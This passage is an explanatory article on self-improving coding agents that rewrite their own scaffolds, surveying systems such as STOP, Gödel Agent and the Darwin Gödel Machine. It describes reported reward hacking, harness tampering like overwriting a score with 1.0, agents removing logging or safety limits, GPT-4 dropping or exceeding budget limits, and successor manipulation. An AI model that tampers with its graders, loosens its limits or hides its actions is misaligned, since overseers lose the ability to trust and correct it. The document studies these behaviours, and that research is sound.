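# Self-improving coding agents that rewrite their own code, and what they show about dispositions toward self-modification

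## What a self-improving coding agent is and why its edits might count as evidence

A self-improving coding agent is software that uses a language model to write programs and can rewrite its own source code in the same way. It changes part of its code, runs the new version on a set of test problems, and keeps or discards the change depending on the results. Researchers have built such systems since at least 2023. Most of the edits they describe are ordinary engineering, such as improving the file editor or adding a second attempt after a failure. But researchers have also reported systems that invented test results, deleted a check or loosened a limit on their own operation. These reports interest AI safety researchers because they might show how a language model behaves once it can change the system it runs in.

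### The model and the program around it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so ordinary software sends it a prompt, carries out any command in the reply, and passes the result back for the next step. This software is called the scaffold, or the harness in many papers from 2026.

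*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. It divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and includes safety constraints in control logic. So an agent that edits its scaffold to do better at a task may be working in the same code that contains its safety constraints.

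Most self-improving coding agents change only Σ. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same for the whole run.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a good small example of a scaffold edit. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands in a terminal and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or replace a whole file, so to correct one character in a thousand-line file, the model had to write out all thousand lines again and could introduce an error in any of them. During the run, the system rewrote this tool so that it could show a chosen range of lines and replace a chosen piece of text, which improved the model's tools but not the model itself.

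Researchers test whether an edit like this helps by using a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks. In SWE-bench, the main benchmark Zhang and colleagues used, the agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to solve it. After 80 rounds of self-modification, their agent's score had risen from 20% to 50%. The gain carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the final one scored 59.5%.

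All of this involves running code that a model has just written and perhaps no person has read. Researchers therefore run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can reach or change. Zhang and colleagues also set a strict time limit on each run.

### From proof to testing

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good offered no algorithm for this, but he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make".

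Jürgen Schmidhuber did, about four decades later. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out, begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

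u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the code alone" includes the option of searching longer and finding something better, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber can prove that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources. However, the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time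 and memory will miss many more.

For agents that run on language models, nobody can derive from axioms whether an edit will help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool. Its effect depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Their system therefore tries the edit and scores the result. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had earlier used GPT-4 to improve a scaffold, also by testing. They called the result "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model itself never changed. *Self-Harness* (2026) likewise proposes an edit, evaluates it, and then accepts or rejects it.

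A Gödel machine's proofs don't guarantee good behaviour, because its utility function may be badly chosen. But it would not accept an edit merely because the edit looked good on fifty test problems. A system that relies on testing can, which leaves it open to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. (Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking.) *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) illustrates this with a mostly harmless scaffold edit that includes two lines to overwrite the agent's accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the program saves it.

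Wang and colleagues use a wider term, harness tampering, for any scaffold edit that breaks the integrity of how versions are run, scored, selected, recorded or passed on. Their definition lets an auditor identify tampering by comparing the code before and after the change, without considering what the model intended. Tampering can therefore be counted, but even a high count doesn't show why the model made the edits.

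### What a disposition is

People usually answer this kind of "why" by naming a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers' stock example is fragility. *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* explains that, on the traditional account, calling a glass fragile means that it would break if something struck it. A glass that never leaves the cupboard is still fragile. Dispositions are interesting for AI because people want to know how a model would act in conditions it has not met yet.

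A model may be able to modify itself without being disposed to do so. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. The model wrote code that changed the weights directly, without any training procedure, and this made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. The result is little evidence of what the model would do if left to itself, because the researchers chose the goal (fewer answers lost to a particular failure, with no drop in accuracy), supplied the tools and blocked some kinds of edit.

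*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compares AI systems with similar abilities and finds that differences in propensities, such as risk aversion, lead to predictable differences in how well they do. The measuring model that *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on gives each task a lower and an upper bound, so a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. For example, a programmer who never clears obstacles out of the way gets nothing finished, while one who always does will sooner or later remove something that was there for a reason.

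A single act doesn't establish a disposition either. Even a sturdy object breaks if it is hit hard enough, so one break doesn't show that it is fragile. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same model with the same prompt may write a bad edit once and never again.

It is also hard to decide how to describe the tendency behind a self-editing agent's changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even for fragility, it is unclear what counts as showing it. Shattering and cracking seem to count, but it is less clear whether splintering does. Similarly, the same edit to a scaffold can be described as "removing a limit" or as "raising the score", and these descriptions would lead us to expect quite different things from the agent next.

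The other difficulty is deciding whose tendency the edits show. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. For a scaffolded agent, there are at least three candidates: the model, the model together with its current scaffold, and the whole loop that generates and selects versions. Prompts alone can make a large difference. *EigenBench* (2025) gave each of five language models five different personas by prompt and had models judge how well one another's answers fitted a set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. The model's share is big enough to suggest that models have tendencies of their own that persist across prompts. But a self-editing agent rewrites its own prompts, so some of its tendencies can change during the run even though its weights do not.

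### Why look at scaffold edits at all

The developers of leading AI systems say that models able to improve autonomously are near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). However, Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Still, a model with real control over its own training could decide what later models are like, so it would be good to know beforehand what it would do with that control.

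Nobody can yet watch a model choose freely how to retrain itself. The model that Fan and colleagues studied changed its own weights, but toward somebody else's goal. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation begins. In one of three conditions, Stroganov told the model that it had no assigned goal and could do as it wished with the tools. A model could test its drafts in trial conversations and declare itself finished at any point.

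The stopping point depended mainly on the model and much less on the condition. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs across the three conditions, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. This looks like a stable difference in how models modify themselves. But these were edits to prompts, and Stroganov's evidence that the models' values held steady comes from the text of those prompts, which may not match how the models would then behave.

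Scaffold-editing agents fall somewhere between these experiments and actual retraining. Their edits are working code rather than statements of preference, the system then runs on that code, and researchers can keep every version and compare it with the one before. But people choose the benchmark, and the frozen model is redesigning its tools rather than its values. A scaffold edit is evidence about retraining only if the same tendency influences both.

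### Four readings of one edit

Suppose an agent's scaffold contains a line that logs every command so that people can review the run later. The agent then produces a new version of itself without that line. The missing line could have four quite different explanations.

The edit may have been an *error*. The model may have left the line out while rewriting a long file, or mistaken it for leftover debugging code. In that case, the edit had no aim behind it and shows only a limit of skill or understanding.

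It may have been *score-seeking*, a general tendency to make any edit that raises the measured score, whether or not the task gets done. Perhaps logging slowed the agent down, a few tasks ran out of time, and removing the line recovered those points. A score-seeking system would have left the logging alone if it hadn't lowered the score, and would have deleted a harmless convenience just as readily if that had raised it. Score-seeking leads to reward hacking when the easiest way to raise the score is something other than doing the task.

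It may have been *limit-loosening*, a tendency to remove restrictions even when doing so earns no points. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which describes another system that edits its own harness, lists a similar risk separately from cheating on the test: the agent may remove safety restrictions from the harness, or it may bypass the task and obtain the answers directly.

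Another possible explanation is *future-shaping*, in which the model removed the log so that nobody would notice and undo changes that later versions were going to inherit. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) has a category for this, "successor system manipulation", which covers actions meant to make a model's goals, values or capabilities outlast the model. This explanation requires the most of the model, which would have to represent that later versions will exist, have some aim concerning what they are like, and make the edit because of that aim. Models can at least express preferences of this sort. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that some models, after further training on descriptions of what they are, more often rejected modifications to themselves in imagined scenarios. Those models had no tools and no access to their own weights, and the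 study did not test whether they would act on these preferences.

More than one of these explanations can apply to a single run, or even a single edit. Carelessness can also be a disposition, though people often treat the two as alternatives. Careless optimization means changing whatever prevents a better result, without regard to its purpose. An agent that does this once may simply have made a mistake, but one that does it whenever a safeguard lowers its score has a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, which is a disposition by the definition above. Score-seeking is therefore as much a disposition as limit-loosening is. Even error can be regular, as in a model that tends to lose lines whenever it rewrites a long file. The explanations differ in what the tendency is directed at, and so in where we should expect to see it again: when files are long, when a safeguard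 lowers the score, when there is a restriction to remove, or when the model can affect what comes after it.

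## How the self-editing loops work and what each system can change

The system that produced an edit partly determines which of these explanations can apply to it. A model that never sees a score can't be aiming to raise it, although a loop that keeps only high-scoring versions will still accumulate edits that happen to raise the score. And a model can hardly shape its successors on purpose if nothing tells it that it will have any. So before looking at what went wrong in particular runs, we need to know what each system showed the model, what it let the model change, and what determined which changes were kept.

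Every system repeats a cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, begin the cycle with a diagnosis step, in which the system searches its records of failed tasks for a recurring cause. They say designs differ mainly in who proposes the edit, what code the edit may change, and where the evaluator is located. They advise developers to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, so that no edit can alter them. Not all of the systems below do this.

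### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is the easiest to write down. Its central part is an *improver*, a short program I with three inputs: a utility function u that scores solutions, an existing solution s, and a language model L. It returns a new solution,

s′ = I(u, s, L)

which should score higher than s under u. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first improver by hand. It asks the model for several better versions of s, scores each of them with u, and returns the best.

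The solutions in STOP are source code, and so is the improver, which means that the improver can work on itself. For that it needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the *meta-utility*, the average utility of the solutions that an improver produces on a set D of downstream tasks, where each task consists of a utility function and a starting solution:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

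Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In the first round, the handwritten improver I₀ prompts GPT-4 for better versions of I₀, tests each one on the downstream tasks, and returns the version whose solutions score best on average, which becomes I₁. In the second round, I₁ runs on its own code to improve it, using whatever method it now contains. GPT-4's proposals included beam search (carrying several of the best candidates forward at each step), genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

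Only the improver checks whether I₁ is better than I₀, and the code it uses for this check can itself be rewritten. If a round makes the improver worse, the next round still starts from the worse version. Zelikman and colleagues therefore warn that a run won't necessarily improve at every step.

The model receives little of this information. Its prompt contains the improver's code and a description of the meta-utility. The description explains that the score is an average over tasks and states any limits on running time and the number of calls, but it doesn't include the tasks.

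The downstream task in the main experiment was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. Average accuracy on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. The loop was the same for all three, so the gains depended on the model being good enough to make useful edits to the improver.

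An improver from the fourth round of a GPT-4 run also beat the original on five tasks that were not used to develop it, though the margin varied widely. It scored 75.1% against the original's 21.2% on 3-SAT, which involves finding solutions to random logical formulas, but 22.1% against 20.6% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

### Gödel Agent and the rate of plain mistakes

Gödel Agent (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces functions in its own memory while it is running, a technique Python programmers call monkey patching. The other systems described here write out a new version of their code and then start it. Gödel Agent's four core actions are reading its current code, testing its current method to get a score, replacing any of its code, and calling its improvement routine again.

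Yin and colleagues write the update as

π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

where π is the agent's method for solving the task, I is its improvement routine, r is the latest score and g is the goal. I appears on both sides, so the routine that makes the changes is one of the things it can change. There is no outside rule for accepting edits either. The agent sees its score on a set of validation problems and chooses whether to continue, try something else or restore an earlier version, for at most 30 iterations.

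Yin and colleagues started the agent from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and tested it with GPT-3.5. Its accuracy rose from 28.0% to 64.2% on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Meta Agent Search, an earlier system in which a fixed agent designs other agents, had reached 53.4%. The gain was much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 29.2% to 34.9%.

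Without restrictions, the agent scored 90.6% on MGSM, mainly because it had begun to ask stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the agent tried six times to get better answers out of the language model and failed. It then replaced that part of its code with an ordinary search algorithm, which solved every puzzle. Both edits were sensible ways to reach the stated goal, and nobody had ruled them out, but either might have surprised a researcher who expected "self-improvement" to mean getting more out of the same model.

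Yin and colleagues ran the optimization 100 times on MGSM. In 92% of the runs, performance dropped temporarily after a bad change. In 14%, the agent ended up worse than it had started. Runs terminated unexpectedly 4% of the time, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement routine and could no longer edit itself.

An agent gains nothing by crashing itself, so these figures give a rough base rate for mistakes. Self-editing agents often damage their own code, sometimes including code that the whole run depends on. When another agent deletes something important, error should therefore be considered as a possible explanation from the start.

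It is only a rough base rate, though. The figures count runs rather than edits, measure lost accuracy rather than lost safeguards, and come from 2024 models. They also depend on the scaffold. When Yin and colleagues removed the part that catches errors and reports them to the agent, the MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. Mistakes also have no particular tendency to raise the score, so if most of the damaging edits a model proposes do raise it, error is a poor explanation for them, however common errors are in general.

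### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can't edit the program that runs the self-editing loop. This program keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one coding agent and grows as agents produce modified versions of themselves.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent. Zhang and colleagues give every agent in the archive some chance, which rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, spell out a similar rule for a successor system. They weight each agent by

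w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, α_mid is the average score of the best three agents, and n is the number of working offspring. Suppose the best three average 50%. An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none gets about 0.27, so the weaker agent is more than twice as likely to be the next parent.

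A model then writes the parent's next task. Its fixed prompt includes the agent's code, the log of the agent's attempt at a benchmark task, the code change the agent submitted, and the benchmark's private tests for that task with their results. The model is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not specific to that task, and to write it as a software issue report. The parent treats the report as an ordinary programming job on its own repository.

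The step that plans an edit therefore has access to detailed information about how an earlier attempt was scored. The agent has no access to the private tests while solving benchmark tasks.

New agents are tested in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, each one first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Agents that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two attempt 200 in total. Even with staged testing, one run took about two weeks. Most agents are scored on at most 60 tasks, so a single lucky or unlucky task moves the score by 1.7 percentage points.

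To join the archive, a new agent has to compile and still be able to edit a codebase, but it doesn't have to beat its parent. Zhang and colleagues want the archive to hold "stepping stones", versions that do poorly themselves but lead to something better. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits in both of the main experiments, which ran for 80 iterations each. It also attempted the tasks in the SWE-bench run, where the score rose from 20% to 50%. For Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the tasks, and the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

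On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the gain was larger, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of the difference probably comes from choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, which favours agents that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks. But much of the improvement was general. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench.

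Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes. In the first, the original agent wrote every edit, instead of each agent editing itself. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which suggests the improved agents in the full system were better at improving themselves. In the second, they removed the archive, so the system always built on its latest working version. A single bad edit then made all later progress harder. The full system did better than either ablated version on both benchmarks.

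### Other ways to choose a parent

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, has an archive too, but always gives the editing job to the best agent so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, define "best" by a utility that also counts money and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

If an agent reaches the 300-second limit on a problem, the system stops it and halves its utility. Because the formula also rewards saving time and money, an agent that solved every problem but spent $10 and just under five minutes on each would get a utility of about 0.5, roughly the same as an agent that gave up immediately at no cost. None of SICA's versions behaved like either of these agents.

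The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work and o3-mini for a reasoning sub-agent, and cost about $7,000 for 15 iterations. The score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%. It was 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. In a separate run on competition maths and graduate-level science, the agent hardly improved. o3-mini was already good at these questions by itself, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's extra reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

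The code that SICA's agent may improve also includes its overseer, a second model that checks what the agent is doing every 30 seconds and can send a warning or cancel the work. Robeyns and colleagues defined two of their four benchmarks within the agent's codebase, so the agent and its scorer are less clearly separated than in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are both built on the assumption that agents with high scores make good parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is often wrong, because an agent can do well on the benchmark and still produce weak descendants. Their system rates a parent by the combined results of its descendants, which it estimates from partial tests. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing these combined results perfectly would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original Gödel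 machine.

According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, the resulting agent, using GPT-5-mini, solved 61.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also solved 40% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark, that are not in Verified. The two figures are not directly comparable because people had removed unsolvable tasks from Verified. On Polyglot, the system beat earlier methods with two to six times less computing power.

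This way of choosing parents favours edits that help later versions, whether or not any model made them for that purpose. A line of agents could therefore appear to plan for its descendants when the selection rule alone produced the pattern.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt used to decide what to improve, and the agent couldn't change it. Hyperagents makes this step editable too. A *hyperagent* is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's instruction is one sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent also receives the location of earlier versions' results and the number of iterations left.

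The agent built by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues improved its Polyglot score from 8.4% to a median of 26.7% over five runs, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They also tested it on tasks outside coding, including predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. Its accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71.0%, though it scored zero at first only because it answered in the wrong format. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59.0% after people had rewritten its fixed prompt for the task, and the difference from 71.0% was not statistically significant.

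Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. They took hyperagents from runs on paper review and robot control, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 iterations to build a grader for olympiad maths solutions. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 63.0%, while the original meta agent made no progress. Transferring only the meta agent worked almost as well, with a gain of 62.0 percentage points, but transferring only the task agent gave a gain of 10.0, which suggests that most of what carried over was skill at making changes.

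The hyperagents' additions to themselves included a tracker for comparing versions and a memory file where a version could record which predecessors had done best, what had gone wrong and what to try next. This matters for the future-shaping explanation because a model in this system knows there will be later versions and writes things to influence them. But doing so is its assigned job, so only an edit that the job doesn't explain could show that it had its own aims for its successors.

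*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable target, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model, and revises the code until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It can see a public score as it works. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system grades each rewritten agent on data withheld from the agent, and the rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is higher. Every version has the same budget, so an agent can't win by spending more.

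In an eight-day run, Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

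However, the human-built agent also wrote all the edits in the main run, and the agent being improved wrote none of them. Srikanth and colleagues put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop in what they call an ignition test. After three runs of 50 steps for each editor, the average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. They consider the test inconclusive. AIDE² can clearly improve a research agent, but nobody has shown that the improved agent is better than the human-built one at making further improvements.

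### What the model can reach

The table below compares the systems, all of which use frozen models.

| System | Model | What it can edit | What stays fixed besides the weights | Who sees the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | GPT-4; also GPT-3.5 and Mixtral | The improver, including the code that picks the best candidate | Tasks, meta-utility, number of rounds, limits on time and calls | The improver's code can call the meta-utility; the model reads a description of it |
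| Gödel Agent | GPT-3.5 in the tests | Its task method and its improvement routine, while running | Goal, evaluation data, cap of 30 iterations | The agent, on validation problems only |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o3-mini for Polyglot tasks | The coding agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Parent selection, archive rule, diagnosis prompt, benchmark, time limit | The diagnosis step, which also sees private tests; not the agent while solving tasks |
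| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini | The agent's codebase, including its overseer | Choice of the best agent as editor, utility formula, limits of $10 and 300 seconds per problem | The editing agent, through the archive |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5-mini; GPT-5 in some tests | Control logic, tools and test scripts | Search procedure, benchmark | The search procedure, which pools descendants' scores |
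| Hyperagents | As in the Darwin Gödel Machine for Polyglot; other closed models elsewhere | The task agent and the meta agent | Scorer, task data, number of iterations, time limit, and parent selection in the main experiments | The meta agent, on training tasks; final test tasks stay hidden |
| AIDE² | Claude Opus 4.7 edits; Gemini 3 Flash does the tasks | The research agent's search method, memory and prompts | Outer-loop agent, acceptance rule, budget per task | The outer-loop agent sees the hidden grade; the research agent sees only public scores |

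The most important difference between the systems is whether the agent can rewrite the rule that selects versions. In the Self-Taught Optimizer and Gödel Agent, the model can rewrite the code that compares versions, so an edit that broke the comparison would take effect at once. In the other systems, later versions inherit an edit only if it satisfies a rule the agent doesn't control. That rule still depends on the score, so an edit that makes the score misleading could pass.

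An agent's code can also affect parts of the system that a table lists as "fixed". In AIDE², one task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch fixed a real bug, but it means that the agent's code could influence how the evaluation ran.

Discussions of these systems often include the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024. It uses a language model to come up with research ideas, edit and run an experiment file, and write a paper about the results. The model can rewrite the experiment file, but it can't change the scaffold that calls the model and runs the file. No later version of the AI Scientist inherits these edits, and Srikanth and colleagues list it under automated research rather than self-referential improvement. The model's edits can provide some evidence about how models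 treat limits on code they are running, but very little about how they would treat their successors.

### Where these systems stand in late 2026

Scores have risen a long way since the first Darwin Gödel Machine runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system that used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to solve 78.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% of Polyglot. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Group-Evolving Agents, which share experience with one another, and a rise from 70.6% to 75.4% for Live-SWE-agent, which makes new tools while it works.

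These scores can't be used to rank the systems, because the models and sets of tasks differ. But Live-SWE-agent started 20 points above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score and gained less than five points from self-modification. Better models and better handwritten scaffolds probably account for much of the progress, and they leave less for a self-editing loop to improve.

A weak model can also limit self-improvement. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) tested a system with three layers of code on text-based games. The first layer plays the game, the second rewrites the first, and the third rewrites the strategy for rewriting. The code that runs the third layer stays frozen. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on games of moderate difficulty but did not improve meaningfully on NetHack, the hardest game. Zhou also points to evidence that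 evolved scaffolds can overfit badly and may do no better than using more computation on each task.

Other researchers are working on parts of the loop that earlier systems left alone. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the Darwin line with what its title calls comparative evolution. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluation changes along with the agent. The researchers reason that an agent stops improving once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. This may well be true, but changing the evaluation also makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means a better agent.

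Ren and colleagues report that self-improving agents in general are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. They describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights, which is presumably part of their appeal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not establish that improvement accelerates.

Many of the newer systems are also less self-referential than the Darwin Gödel Machine. In most of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia compare, a separate coding model edits the harness of the agent that does the tasks. Self-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine are among the few in which the same model does the tasks and edits the harness. If a separate model deletes a safeguard from another agent's harness, the edit may be evidence of how that model treats safeguards, but it can't show how a model treats limits on itself.

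## Dropped budget limits and a disabled sandbox in the Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer was one of the first of these systems. Zelikman and colleagues searched its output for edits that got around restrictions, reporting their findings in 2023 and publishing the final paper in 2024. Most of the edits came from an early version of GPT-4, so the rates below are not estimates for current models. One experiment is still unusual because it collected thousands of independent edits from the same model and prompt, with no loop choosing among them. This makes it possible to study the model's proposals separately from the effects of selection.

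### Limits that disappeared in rewriting

An improver that tries more candidates usually finds a better one, so Zelikman and colleagues limited how often it could call the utility function, how often it could call the language model, and how many samples it could request per call. One description they gave the model allows six calls with six samples each, or 36 candidates.

At first, the seed improver's prompt included the budget limits, but GPT-4's revisions of the improver often left them out for "simplification". The improver contains the prompt for the next round, so once a revision drops the limits, the prompt for the following revision may not include them. If a later program exceeds the limits, the model may have written it from a prompt that didn't mention them.

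Zelikman and colleagues also saw attempts at reward hacking in later rounds. They moved the limits into the description of the utility function, which an improver receives as input and doesn't rewrite. But they thought a model might pay less attention to limits that are separate from the code it is improving.

In another test, the limits stayed in place but were not strictly enforced. Most programs kept to the limits at first. But the programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver picked those.

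Zelikman and colleagues give no numbers for this. GPT-4 mostly complied, but the selection step then favoured the minority of programs that didn't. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms, in which an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations may keep favouring unsafe updates.

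### A second language model object

An improver calls the language model through a software object that counts the calls and enforces the limits. In at least one proposal, GPT-4 wrote code that created new objects with larger limits. Of the budget findings, this one sounds most like deliberate evasion.

The code that Zelikman and colleagues published looks more muddled than that. The program splits its work into several rounds and creates a new language model object for each. It calculates each object's allowance, which it calls a "sub-budget", by dividing the remaining utility evaluations by the remaining rounds, even though utility evaluations and language model calls have separate limits. It copies the limit on responses per call from the original object unchanged.

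With 37 utility evaluations and six responses per call, the program would run seven rounds and request 42 responses, only 17% more than the 36 the limits allowed. Code meant to get unlimited calls could simply have used a large number, so the arithmetic looks more like a failed attempt to divide up a fixed budget.

The description of the meta-utility also included the line that creates such an object, with its limits as arguments, so GPT-4 didn't need to discover that this was possible. In an earlier seed improver that Zelikman and colleagues wrote, creating a language model object was the normal way to call the model. None of this rules out evasion, but an error explains the program at least as easily.

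An improver from the tenth round of a run has a similar slip. It reads its remaining budget, counts down, and stops when nothing is left. It also caps the number of messages at the per-call limit, but the next line multiplies the result by a factor of up to two. Zelikman and colleagues print this program as an example of successful self-improvement and don't list it among the circumvention attempts. The program shows how easily ordinary code for "adaptive sampling" can exceed a limit that the same code is meant to stay within.

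### An accuracy of over 1000%

The most extreme score in the paper came from a bug in the evaluator. In the parity puzzle, a program predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each of 20 test strings. The original scoring code counted the predictions that matched the true labels and divided by the number of test strings. Zelikman and colleagues had not considered that a program might return its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. When one did, the code reported an accuracy of over 1000% instead of an error.

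NumPy, the Python library they used for the calculation, makes this easy. Suppose a program returns its 20 predictions as a column and the true labels are in a flat list. NumPy then compares every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons instead of 20. If half the labels are 1, exactly 200 of these comparisons match, whatever the predictions are. Dividing by 20 gives 10, or 1000%. If one label is more common and the predictions favor it, the result is even higher.

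So if both returned their answers in the wrong shape, a program that guessed at random could score about as well as one that had solved the puzzle, and either would beat every program that returned its answers in the right shape. This is reward hacking, but nothing in the paper suggests that GPT-4 was aiming for it. Programmers often get array shapes wrong, and people wrote the flawed code that turned this mistake into a record score.

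A score of 1000% was easy to notice, but a bug that raised accuracy from 60% to 75% would have looked like progress. The scoring code in the paper now flattens both arrays before comparing them.

### Ten thousand proposals and a sandbox flag

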